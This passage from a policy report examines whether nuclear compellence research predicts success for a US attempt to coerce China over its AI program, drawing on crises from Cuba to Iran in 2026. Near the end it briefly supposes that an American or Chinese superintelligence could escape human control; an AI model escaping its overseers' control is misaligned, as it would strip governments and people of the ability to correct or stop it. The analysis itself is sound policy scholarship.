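Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having an assured second-strike capability, though they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises. *Threading the Needle* similarly argues, from theory, that a target is more likely to make concessions after a limited conventional defeat if the challenger can retaliate with nuclear weapons, because the target then has a reason not to escalate. If this is right, the United States would need to keep its ability to retaliate in order to coerce China, but that ability wouldn't give it an advantage as long as China could retaliate too.

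### Who makes threats, and how much they demand

Governments choose when to make threats and when to give in before receiving one. The threats available for study therefore differ systematically from those that were never made, a problem called a *selection effect*. If strong states usually get their way before anyone issues an ultimatum, a list of ultimatums will miss most of the influence their strength gives them.

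Kroenig, Noel and Krieger tried to account for this by counting opportunities to make threats as well as the threats themselves. They found that nuclear-armed states tried to compel another state about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and other states about once in 16,000. Nuclear-armed states therefore succeeded far more often per opportunity, roughly once in 5,000 compared with once in 69,000, even though each threat was no more likely to work. They also found that nuclear-armed states had threatened states with fewer or no nuclear weapons 49 times since 1945, and had never threatened a state with more.

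The contrast between 49 threats and zero is less striking than it looks. Of the 49, 42 were against states with no nuclear weapons, which have always far outnumbered nuclear-armed states. If an opportunity means one pair of states in one year, which roughly fits the totals, nuclear-armed states had perhaps a thousand opportunities to threaten a state with a larger arsenal. The usual rate is one threat per thousand opportunities, so we would expect about one such threat, and finding none is not very surprising.

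A fairer comparison uses only pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons. In those pairs, the state with the larger arsenal made all seven compellent threats. If arsenal size were irrelevant, the chance of that would be 1 in 128. The pattern is probably real, but the threats came from just three countries (four from the Soviet Union, two from the United States and one from India), and a country with more warheads than its opponent often also has a stronger army and wider interests.

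Success per threat, not per opportunity, is also the right measure for a government that has already decided to threaten its rival, such as an American administration about to issue an ultimatum over a training run. Since 1945, threats by nuclear challengers have worked about one time in five, mostly against targets much weaker than China. The number of attempts matters more to Beijing, because it indicates how likely China is to face a threat.

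Success rates can also mislead because stronger states may demand more. A political scientist at the University at Buffalo made this argument against both studies on Duck of Minerva during the 2013 exchange. In his example, a strong challenger and a weak one each want a piece of disputed territory. A war would leave the strong challenger with 80 percent of the territory and the weak one with 20 percent. Each faces a defender who is equally likely to be reluctant to fight or quite willing to. The reluctant defender considers war as bad as losing another 10 percent of the territory, and the willing one considers it as bad as losing another 1 percent.

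The strong challenger can safely demand 81 percent of the territory, because even the willing defender would rather hand that over than fight. If it demands 90 percent, only the reluctant defender gives in, so it succeeds half the time. The weak challenger can safely demand 21 percent, and if it gambles on 30 percent, it also succeeds half the time. The two gambles therefore have the same success rate, even though the strong challenger gets 81 or 90 percent of the territory when its demand is accepted and the weak one gets 21 or 30.

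Strength could be extremely valuable to a state without raising the success rate of its threats. The United States failed to coerce Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990–91 and 2003, and Serbia in 1999, and it fought all of them afterward. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite these failures as support for their argument, but a state strong enough to fight if the target refuses has less reason to make a modest demand. The Buffalo post concludes that researchers would need to measure what each side gets, and that this is probably impossible.

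The same reasoning applies to a leading state's demands over AI. If a wider lead prompted Washington to demand that Beijing dismantle its program, rather than just accept inspections as before, Washington's threats might fail as often as they used to. That wouldn't prove the lead was worthless, because Washington might have won inspections quite easily if it had asked only for those.

Strength may even win concessions without a threat. In *General Nuclear Compellence* (2019), Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that research on crises overlooks how nuclear weapons change the behavior of allies and adversaries outside any crisis. A government might quietly cancel a project because it expected a stronger rival to object. This possibility is difficult to test because no dataset of threats would record the cancellation.

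### When the target has already decided to resist

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both camps have misread the evidence, partly because their data contain so few nuclear threats. A nuclear-armed state can be in a dispute in which its nuclear weapons don't matter. H-Diplo's roundtable compares this to a police officer directing traffic, whose gun probably has no bearing on whether drivers obey. Downes and Glaser counted only demands for change accompanied by an explicit or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon, and found ten such threats since 1945, in nine cases. Two of these barely qualified.

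Three of the ten threats plausibly succeeded: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. The Soviet side also achieved some of its aims in the Cuban crisis. The threat against Japan is the only success from the four years when the United States alone had atomic weapons. Three out of ten matches the overall success rate on Sechser's list, but with so few cases this could easily be a coincidence. If we treat the ten as a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

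Downes and Glaser use these cases to distinguish two ways nuclear threats arise. Usually a dispute escalates gradually, and a government that is too weak or doesn't care enough drops out early. The governments still involved when someone makes a nuclear threat are therefore fairly evenly matched in interests and capabilities combined. By then, knowing who has more missiles, or even who has more at stake, doesn't help much to predict the winner. The result depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis, which may be why shows of force predict success on Sechser's list and other factors don't.

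Sometimes, though, a nuclear threat surprises the target. The target entered the conflict without taking the threat into account, so it never had the chance to drop out. Japan's leaders, for example, did not know in advance that the United States had an atomic bomb. In such cases, Downes and Glaser expect a large advantage in nuclear capability to make the threat more likely to succeed, because the target must suddenly revise its calculations.

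A confrontation over AI would probably resemble the gradual crises. Chinese leaders can follow American AI progress through public releases, and they have kept their own program going through years of export controls. If they were still refusing when an ultimatum arrived, they would probably have considered the American lead and decided to resist anyway. The surprise cases are more encouraging for a leading state, since it might reveal an AI-enabled weapon that its rival hadn't imagined. But Japan had no nuclear weapons, and surprising a nuclear-armed government with a threat to its survival would be far more dangerous.

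Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin take the idea of selection further in *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority* (2023). As Downes and Glaser summarize their argument, a state with a small arsenal will stay in a nuclear crisis only if it cares a great deal about the outcome, while a state with a large arsenal may stay over something minor. The weaker state's threats are then easier to believe. This is close to the claim that stakes matter more than strength, but here the stakes differ because weak states with little at stake have already backed down. Downes and Glaser don't accept that the state with the smaller arsenal always cares more. They also point out that Fanlo and Sukin tested the argument on Kroenig's set of crises, few of which involved a nuclear threat.

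Selection remains central in the version of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that *Security Studies* published in 2026 (Downes and Glaser). In a separate, continuing debate, Green, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, agree that there are different types of nuclear crisis but disagree about how to classify them. Until scholars settle this, it will be hard to say which past crises a dispute over AI would most resemble.

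### Do higher stakes predict who wins?

The statistics offer little support for the view that stakes decide coercive disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that the stakes of a crisis had no significant effect on whether the threat succeeded. However, they measured the stakes of the dispute as a whole, while brinkmanship theory is about the difference between the two sides' stakes. A border province might be vital to both governments or to only one, and the theory makes different predictions in those two cases.

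The strongest predictor Sechser and Fuhrmann found is a variable called "resolve", which records whether the challenger made a show of force. It does not measure how much the target would lose by complying or how much risk either government was willing to run. The result therefore supports the claim that challengers do better when they back their words with visible military action, but not the claim that resolve matters more than strength.

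Kroenig comes closer to measuring each side's stakes, and his results are mixed. States were more likely to win crises nearer their own territory, as one would expect if governments care more about what happens close to home. The gravity of the threat a state faced made no significant difference. That fits poorly with the argument that a rival will refuse to dismantle its AI program because the threat to it is so grave. But Kroenig had data on only 26 pairs of states, so he could easily have missed a real effect.

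Selection makes the missing effect of stakes even less informative. In Powell's model, the less resolute side gives in early whenever it can see that it will lose. If real states do the same, the cases with the most lopsided stakes, where stakes should matter most, would rarely enter the data. Selection would hide the effect of superior strength in the same way, so either side of the debate can use it to explain away a missing effect.

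Even without selection, the crises often don't separate the two explanations, because both favor the same side. The United States won over Cuba in 1962 and over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba, in 1970. It was much closer to Cuba than the Soviet Union was and, by Kroenig's measure, had nuclear superiority. The Soviet Union was likewise both closer and superior in the 1979 crisis over Afghanistan. The 1961 Berlin crisis does more to separate the explanations, because the Soviet Union prevailed with fewer nuclear weapons than the United States but more at stake in a city surrounded by its East German ally. The 1995–96 Taiwan crisis supports the opposite conclusion if one counts it as an American victory, since the island is much closer to China.

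Research on conventional conflicts offers some indirect evidence. According to a commenter on the Buffalo post, a book by the political scientist Patricia Sullivan finds that military capabilities predict outcomes very strongly when a challenger can achieve its aims by brute force, but matter very little when the target has to change its behavior voluntarily. This fits Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion. Something other than strength could therefore decide whether a government complies, but the finding doesn't show that stakes do.

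Christopher Gelpi and Michael Griesdorf examined 422 crises from 1918 to 1994 in *Winners or Losers?* (2001) and found evidence that democracies benefit because their leaders would suffer politically at home for backing down. This finding, too, is about how governments make their resolve believable. It doesn't show that the side with more to lose usually wins.

The claim that stakes matter more than strength therefore rests mainly on the logic of brinkmanship and on case studies. The statistical studies are compatible with it, and they give a leading state good reason to doubt that superiority alone will make its threats succeed. But their results would be much the same if stakes mattered only a little, or if strength had most of its effect before a crisis began.

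Richard Betts reconstructed many of the Cold War's nuclear threats from declassified documents and other sources in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987). He concluded that American presidents who made such threats were neither consciously bluffing nor prepared to face the consequences if the threats failed. Powell's formula assumes that a government enters a crisis knowing the maximum risk it will accept, even if it hides the figure from its opponent. If Betts is right, presidents sometimes made nuclear threats without having worked out how far they would go, so an opponent trying to estimate their resolve had no settled limit to estimate.

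## Why do weaker governments refuse demands that touch their survival?

Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* studies American crises with much weaker states and argues that no credible threat will persuade a government to accept a demand that would end it while it can still resist. Haun distinguishes the survival of the state, which must keep its homeland and control its own foreign policy, from the survival of the regime, which a coup or revolt could end. A leader's own survival is a separate matter, because a leader can lose office and live comfortably abroad, or die while the regime continues under a successor.

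Many of the demands that governments refuse would not bring them down immediately if they complied. A government could hand over its uranium or switch off its largest data centers and still be in office the next morning. The main explanations for why it might refuse concern what the challenger would do after it complied.

### Conceding invites further demands

States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes these failures to the target's concern for its reputation. A target that gives in may look easy to push around, so it stands to lose more than what it concedes. A challenger can offset this loss by demanding less or compensating the target, but Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate the loss and therefore offer too little.

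Sechser presents a related model in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. A challenger demands a share of something the target owns, and the target either accepts or fights a war for all of it. The challenger wins a war with probability *p*. War costs a tough target *k* and a weak target a larger amount, *K*, and the challenger doesn't know which kind it faces. If there is only one dispute, a target accepts any demand up to *p* plus its own cost of war, because fighting would leave it no better off. With invented values of *p* = 0.6, *k* = 0.1 and *K* = 0.3, a tough target would give up at most 70 percent and a weak one 90 percent.

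A possible second dispute changes the weak target's calculation. If it accepts the 90 percent demand, the challenger learns that it is weak and will demand 90 percent again. If it fights, the challenger takes it for a tough target and demands only 70 percent next time. In the first dispute, the weak target therefore accepts no more than

*p* + *K* − *δ*(*K* − *k*),

where *δ* is the present value of the second dispute, allowing for the chance that it never happens. If *δ* is 0.5, the most the weak target will give up falls from 90 to 80 percent. If *δ* is 1, it falls to 70 percent, and the weak target holds out for as much as a tough one would.

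As in the Buffalo political scientist's territorial example, the challenger can make a safe demand or gamble on a larger one that only a weak target would accept. It does better by gambling if the chance that the target is tough is below (*K* − *k*)/(*K* + *c*), where *c* is the challenger's own cost of war. A stronger challenger suffers less in a war and does more harm to the target, so it gambles more readily. A moderately strong challenger with *c* = 0.1, *k* = 0.05 and *K* = 0.15 gambles when the chance of facing a tough target is below 40 percent. For a stronger one, with *c* = 0.05 and the values of *k* and *K* used earlier in this report, the cutoff is 57 percent. If every probability of facing a tough target is equally likely, as Sechser assumes, the first challenger's threats fail 8 percent of the time and the second's fail 16 percent.

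The model also implies that threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for resolve, because challengers demand less of them. It doesn't assume that a second dispute is more likely when the challenger is stronger, although a real government might well expect a much stronger opponent to make another demand.

Sechser's main example is Finland. In the autumn of 1939, Stalin demanded a naval base at Hankö, land near Leningrad and islands in the Gulf of Finland. He thought the Finns wouldn't dare to fight, and barely reduced his demands. Finland refused. Coercion had failed, and the Soviet Union invaded. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died before Finland sued for peace and ceded more than Stalin had originally asked for. But the land and the base would have made a later Soviet attack easier, which gave Finnish leaders a reason to refuse that was unrelated to reputation.

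### Some concessions make it harder to resist later

A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and incentive to break it. James Fearon applied the idea to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One of his examples was territory that would help its owner win the next war. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can prevent a settlement even when both governments know everything about each other.

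Suppose two governments dispute something worth 100. The challenger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war for all of it, but the challenger would lose 5 and the target 10 from the fighting itself. On average, war would leave the challenger with 55 and the target with 30, so both would prefer a settlement that gave the challenger 60 and the target 40. Now suppose the settlement requires the target to surrender its missiles, and that without them the challenger's chance of winning would rise to 90 percent. Fighting would then be worth nothing to the target, so the challenger could demand everything. Because nothing would make the challenger keep a promise to settle for 60, the target does better to fight while it still has the missiles.

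Conceding to a demand that touches its survival makes the target weak, rather than revealing that it is weak as in Sechser's model, so a reputation for toughness would not help. Czechoslovakia gave up its fortified borderlands to Germany in 1938, and Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands less than six months later. Haun counts this and the Soviet demands on Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the rare cases in which threats won homeland territory. The Soviet Union annexed all three countries in 1940. These governments yielded despite the danger, so a commitment problem doesn't make refusal certain, but their fate shows why a government might refuse.

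Haun thinks survival explains failed coercion better than commitment problems do. He thinks weak states resist mainly because of what a concession would do to them now, and less because of its effect on future crises. These motives are hard to tell apart when a concession would both endanger a state now and weaken it in later crises, as in the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition of 34 nations had been bombing Iraq for weeks when Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet-brokered plan to withdraw from Kuwait in 21 days. President George H. W. Bush gave him 48 hours. To leave that quickly, the Iraqi army would have had to abandon its heavy weapons and prepared defenses, exposing Iraq's southern border and making a revolt more likely. Saddam was willing to give up Kuwait but not his army, and the coalition drove his forces out. The Shia and Kurdish revolts that followed suggest that his fears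 were reasonable.

### The target doubts that compliance will spare it

Every coercive threat implies a promise to spare a target that complies. Making both believable at the same time is hard, a problem Pauly (2024) calls the "assurance dilemma" in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. He explains in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his 2025 book, that what a coercer does to strengthen its threat also weakens the promise.

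A simple inequality captures the problem. Let *L* be what the target loses by complying and *H* the harm from punishment. The target thinks punishment will follow refusal with probability *m* and compliance with probability *q*. It should comply only if

*L* < (*m* − *q*)*H*.

Suppose the target would lose 20 by complying and 100 if punished. If *m* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 50 and the target complies. The coercer then moves bombers into range, and its leaders call the target's government evil. This raises *m* to 0.9, but it also raises *q* to 0.8 because the target now suspects that the coercer wants it gone. The right-hand side falls to 10, so the target refuses the demand even though it finds the threat more believable than before.

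Before the Gulf War, for example, once Bush had spent money and political capital preparing to fight, the White House was afraid that Saddam would comply and withdraw from Kuwait, according to Haun. Withdrawal would have saved Kuwait but also spared the Republican Guard, the elite force that Washington wanted to destroy.

A coercer's promise not to punish a target that complies becomes harder to believe as the coercer gets stronger. Many theorists took this promise for granted, reasoning that punishment takes resources and that a coercer that already has what it wants should have no reason to inflict it. That reasoning is weaker when the coercer can easily punish a weak target, and weaker still if complying has left the target unable to hit back. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a coercer's power and its reputation for restraint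 determine whether targets believe its assurances. A much more powerful state therefore needs a better reputation for restraint, and the steps that make its threats frightening rarely help it build one.

Pauly adds several reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. The coercer may have other demands. In the 1980s, South African leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they gave up their nuclear weapons program. A second enemy may attack even if the first is satisfied. Complying may also reveal secrets that prompt new threats. A coercer can address these fears by tying each punishment to one demand, controlling others who might punish the target anyway, and showing the target what the coercer already knows.

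### Iraq and Libya

After the Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and enforced the demand with sanctions and inspections. The United States and its allies, which controlled much of Iraq's airspace, also bombed the country several times. Pauly finds that this coercion worked well at first. Iraq destroyed its program and admitted inspectors, but officials disclosed only as much as they thought their opponents already knew, and none of the disclosures ended the sanctions. Saddam eventually told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." In terms of the inequality, he thought *q* was about as high as *m*. This evidence is unusually good because it comes from private meetings that Saddam's government recorded, but it doesn't rule out other motives, such as wanting Iran to remain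 unsure about Iraq's weapons.

In September 2002, President George W. Bush demanded that Iraq disclose and abandon its weapons. Haun argues that Bush had already decided on war and was counting on diplomacy to fail. In March 2003, Bush made a final demand that Saddam and his sons leave Iraq within 48 hours. Saddam refused, and American-led forces invaded and took Baghdad in about three weeks. The invasion was brute force, and complying with the earlier demand would probably not have prevented it. The Iraqi state survived, but the regime fell, and a new Iraqi government executed Saddam in 2006.

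Libya was also far too weak to defend itself against the United States, but coercion succeeded there. In 2003, Washington and London wanted Muammar Qaddafi to give up his nuclear weapons program, which was still years from producing a weapon. That December, six days after American troops captured Saddam, he announced that he would. Pauly finds that the invasion of Iraq and Saddam's capture led Qaddafi to ask for more assurance, because he suspected that his opponents would disarm him and then attack, which suggests that fear alone did not persuade him. The American and British governments kept potential spoilers out of the talks. They also showed Libya intelligence from the A. Q. Khan network, which had supplied its nuclear equipment, so that Qaddafi knew a confession would tell them little new.

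The timing doesn't show whether threats or assurances mattered more, since Qaddafi would hardly have needed assurances without the threat. Yielding also barely weakened his existing ability to resist, because he had no bomb to give up. Libya expected sanctions relief too, and rewards have helped persuade several other governments to renounce nuclear weapons.

In 2011, the UN Security Council demanded that Qaddafi stop attacking civilians during an uprising, and Western leaders soon said that he had to go. He kept fighting, though he had no real defense against NATO aircraft. Haun classifies the case as one in which the United States abandoned coercion for brute force. American and British air power helped the rebels overthrow Qaddafi, whom they killed that October. The promise behind the 2003 deal had lasted less than eight years. We can't know whether he would have had a weapon by 2011 if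 he had kept the program, but any government later asked to disarm could see that he had disarmed and then been overthrown.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran had made concessions under threat before. Pauly writes that it scaled back its weapons work in 2003 out of fear of an American attack, although nobody had tried to reassure it. This fits the inequality, in which a large enough *H* can make up for a poor assurance. But Iran's concessions were partial, and some of the work went underground. In 2015, Iran accepted inspections and limits on its program in exchange for relief from sanctions. Pauly credits American efforts to separate the nuclear dispute from others, and notes that Iran began negotiating only after the threat of an Israeli attack had faded. New leaders and the benefits on offer are also plausible explanations. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

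In 2025, Trump's negotiators demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and Iran refused. Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the next planned round of talks, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran fired missiles at Israel but couldn't keep Israeli aircraft out of its skies. The strikes destroyed buildings and centrifuges by brute force, but they didn't secure a promise to stop enriching. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors soon afterward.

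The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The regime survived despite the enormous disparity in force, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

After a ceasefire in April, threats and offers together produced a partial agreement. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Fighting resumed in July. According to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), the agreement broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil used to pass. The nuclear terms alone therefore do not explain the collapse. By disrupting that traffic, Iran can also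 hurt its opponents in a way that Iraq and Libya could not.

By November, Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would get rid of its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to a senior source cited by ETV Bharat (2026). Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) lists the uranium and inspectors' lack of access among the sticking points, so two wars had not settled either issue. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed. An Iranian spokesman accused the United States of attacking during negotiations, according to Amar Ujala (2026). Such complaints help a government justify asking for more, so it has an incentive to make them even if they don't explain its decisions.

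Iran's position on the uranium itself is better evidence. Araghchi was willing to discuss the stockpile, but The Times of Israel's *Iran's FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026) reports that he ruled out letting it leave the country. Iran could enrich diluted uranium again if the United States broke its word, but it could not recover uranium it had shipped abroad. A government worried about a commitment problem would set roughly this limit, though national pride could also explain it.

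American statements did little to assure Iran. In late November, Trump said that if he took any action he would certainly bomb Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site, and that Iran could do nothing about it. In the same remarks, carried by Sky News Arabia, he said he was giving Iran every chance to make a deal. On December 1, with a naval blockade of Iran's ports in place, he said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer," as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), while Iranian officials vowed to break the blockade. The blockade is a form of compellence, and by early December it had not produced an agreement. If Washington no longer wants one, Iran can't end the pressure by complying.

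### Threatened governments that gave in

In 1994 the United States coerced Haiti's military rulers into giving up power, but only when an invasion was hours away. The army had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, and President Clinton demanded his return. Haiti's small army had no chance against the American invasion force. Former president Jimmy Carter was still negotiating in Port-au-Prince when the first paratroopers took off. The junta then agreed to step down, and American troops landed without a fight.

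The demand on Haiti's junta ended its regime but did not threaten the Haitian state or the rulers' lives. The agreement provided for an amnesty, the junta's leader, Raoul Cédras, went into exile in Panama, and the American government rented his houses. Personal safety abroad may persuade a small group of rulers to give up power. It is less likely to persuade a large ruling party, whose members can't all go into exile. Saddam Hussein refused to leave Iraq even when an invasion was about to begin.

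Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, held out longer. Early in 1999, NATO demanded that he withdraw his forces from most of Kosovo and admit NATO troops. It also demanded free passage for those troops through the rest of Yugoslavia. He refused. NATO bombed Serbia for eleven weeks without losing anyone in combat, and in June he withdrew his forces from Kosovo. This was coercion, since the Serbian army could have fought on and NATO had not taken the province by force.

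The terms had changed by then. NATO no longer asked for free passage for its troops outside Kosovo, the United Nations would administer the province, and Kosovo would formally remain part of Yugoslavia. Milošević could therefore yield without giving up his office. But the milder demand was probably only part of the reason he yielded, because the bombing had also become heavier, Russia had stopped backing his refusal, and NATO governments were discussing a ground invasion. He also lost control of a province that Serbs considered part of their homeland, which does not fit easily with Haun's theory.

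Syria yielded faster in 1970, when it withdrew its tanks from Jordan within days of sending them in. Jordanian forces were resisting well, and Israel's air force was ready to join them with American backing. Haun argues that Syria could safely withdraw because the demand didn't threaten its survival, while losing its air force to the Israelis might have. By withdrawing, Syria kept its territory and its air force, which fighting on would have put at risk. A government facing a demand to disarm tries to protect those same things by refusing.

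## Would giving up its AI program threaten a rival government's survival?

The loss from giving up an AI program is much harder for a government to estimate than the loss of missiles or a border province. China's Communist Party ruled for decades without frontier AI, so the danger would come later, if the United States kept its own AI and became strong enough to dictate terms to China or bring down its rulers. How much Chinese leaders fear this depends on how powerful they expect AI to become.

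### What China's government wants from AI

China's official plans treat AI mainly as a source of economic growth. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on adoption and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach adoption rates of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China can meet those targets without building superintelligence.

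In his speeches, Xi Jinping seems more worried about another country pulling ahead. In July 2026 he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and urged governments to adopt open-source AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he asked for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Xi may well mean what he says, but China is in second place and has an obvious interest in arguing that no country should win.

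Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry responding in September that it respected the American wording, though the ministry kept using its own. This is weak evidence, but it fits IAPS's judgment that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, an American breakthrough could take Beijing by surprise.

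AI also helps the party stay in power. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) reports that Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and that companies are trying out AI for surveillance, censorship and even predicting dissent. These uses affect the regime's survival more directly than economic growth does. Much of this work probably doesn't need the most advanced models, though, so a cap on large training runs would leave most of it unaffected.

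China's army also benefits from the country's AI program. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes a decade-old policy of moving civilian technologies such as AI to the military, with the party directing private companies toward its goals. So Beijing would probably treat a demand to stop its "civilian" AI program as a demand to limit its armed forces.

Beijing's actions on chips may be more informative than its statements. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy with a license, while it tried to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its fate within two or three years would presumably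 want every chip it could get. China's small orders suggest that Beijing worries more about long-term dependence on American suppliers. But Bessent was defending his own government's policy, and Chinese laboratories that can get smuggled chips or rent foreign data centers need licensed H200s less.

On this evidence, Beijing considers AI very important to its wealth and power but probably doesn't yet think its survival depends on it. An American ultimatum could change that by itself. Chinese leaders would ask why Washington was willing to risk a war over AI, and might conclude that AI mattered more than they had thought.

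Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS review, estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By near-total disempowerment he means that either the party falls or China stops being a great power. His estimate is fairly high because he expects Chinese leaders to understand AI much better in the coming years.

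### What each demand would cost Beijing

The danger of *accepting inspection* depends on what the inspectors need to see. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to examine military and economic secrets. In China they might also come across police and censorship systems. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary civilian AI. Inspectors who only counted chips at the largest sites would learn less than inspectors who examined the models, but what they learned could still help an attacker, as discussed earlier.

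China might lose little from a *cap on the largest training runs* if it bound both countries. China would keep the AI it already uses and would no longer have to fear the United States pulling far ahead. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, so the cap would probably hold back American companies more.

Some American hawks oppose a shared slowdown. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that slowing everyone else down would help China because it is behind, and that Beijing would break rules that Washington obeyed. If the paper is right that a slowdown favors China, Washington might not need threats to get Beijing to agree to one, but it would still need good inspectors to check that Beijing complied.

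A cap on China alone would harm it much more, because the United States already has five times as much computing power and would use that advantage to build better models year after year.

*Stopping frontier development* would put China further behind if the United States carried on. Drexel says that Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months. A two-year halt would add two years to that gap, and perhaps more if American companies used AI to speed up their research.

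*Dismantling the program* would also take away the option to resume. If the United States kept its AI, China could be permanently exposed to whatever that AI made possible. This demand most resembles those that Haun's weak states refused. But unlike Iraq and Libya, which had no nuclear weapons, China could still destroy American cities after dismantling every data center. Its survival would be in danger only if American AI could one day neutralize its nuclear arsenal or bring down the party without a war.

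James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts that AI will ever make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that what leaders believe matters more than what is technically true. A government that wrongly believed a rival could carry out such a strike might attack to prevent it.

### How a bigger lead can stiffen resistance

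Suppose the leading state makes a modest one-sided demand. The rival would lose 10 by giving in if the leading state then left it alone, but 90 if the leading state went on to dominate it. Let *f* be the probability that the rival gives to domination. Its expected payoff from submitting is then

*s* = −10 − 80*f*.

With the rival's other payoffs from the earlier example (*w* = 10 and *d* = −100), its resolve is

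*R* = (20 + 80*f*)/110.

If the rival has no fear of domination, its resolve is 0.18, below the leading state's 0.25. Its resolve exceeds the leading state's once *f* passes about 9 percent. Chinese leaders could therefore be the more resolute side even if they thought American domination quite unlikely.

A bigger lead might also protect the leading state in a war. In the earlier example, halving the harm it would suffer raised its resolve from 0.25 to 0.43. Suppose the rival puts the risk of domination at 5 percent before the lead grows and 40 percent afterward. The rival's resolve then rises from 0.22 to 0.47, so the leading state goes from slightly more resolute than its rival to slightly less, even though it has become stronger and safer.

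These numbers are invented, but the two effects probably do go together. The ability to find submarines or intercept missiles would reduce the harm China could do to the United States, and it would also make Chinese leaders fear domination. Washington could keep such an ability secret to avoid frightening them, but then couldn't use it to coerce them.

A growing lead could also discourage the rival. If China's leaders lost hope of catching up, they would gain less from keeping their program. In the last example, lowering *w* from 10 to 0 reduces the rival's resolve from 0.47 to 0.42, about equal to the leading state's.

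Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is for now close enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire thinks this makes cooperation harder. It may also make a crisis less likely, because a government that expects to catch up has little reason to take desperate risks. Washington is trying to widen the gap, and in November the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. China would probably resist most fiercely if the American lead grew fast enough to end its hope of catching up while it could still retaliate.

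### What the leading state has at stake

American leaders don't currently talk as if Chinese AI could destroy the United States. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called super intelligence "almost completely good" and opposed any attempt to "control or stifle" it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, but the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

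A government that believes it can protect itself by staying ahead has little reason to risk war over its rival's program, since it would still be ahead if its demand failed. Delaney also doubts that the American public cares much about strategic supremacy, but thinks it would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war.

Washington would have much more at stake if it decided that being ahead in AI would not protect it, perhaps because it expected China to overtake it or feared that a Chinese system would escape human control. Its resolve could then almost match China's, and China could no longer count on Washington to back down first.

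Fear of losing control, however, is a poor reason to demand that only China stop, because an American system might escape control too. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the American government is 90 percent sure it could control its own superintelligence. The government also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and that this would be as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore goes ahead, preferring a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to a 20 percent one. If both countries could reliably stop, it would face neither risk. A government with these beliefs has a good reason to press China hard, but an even better reason to accept the same limits itself.

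### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

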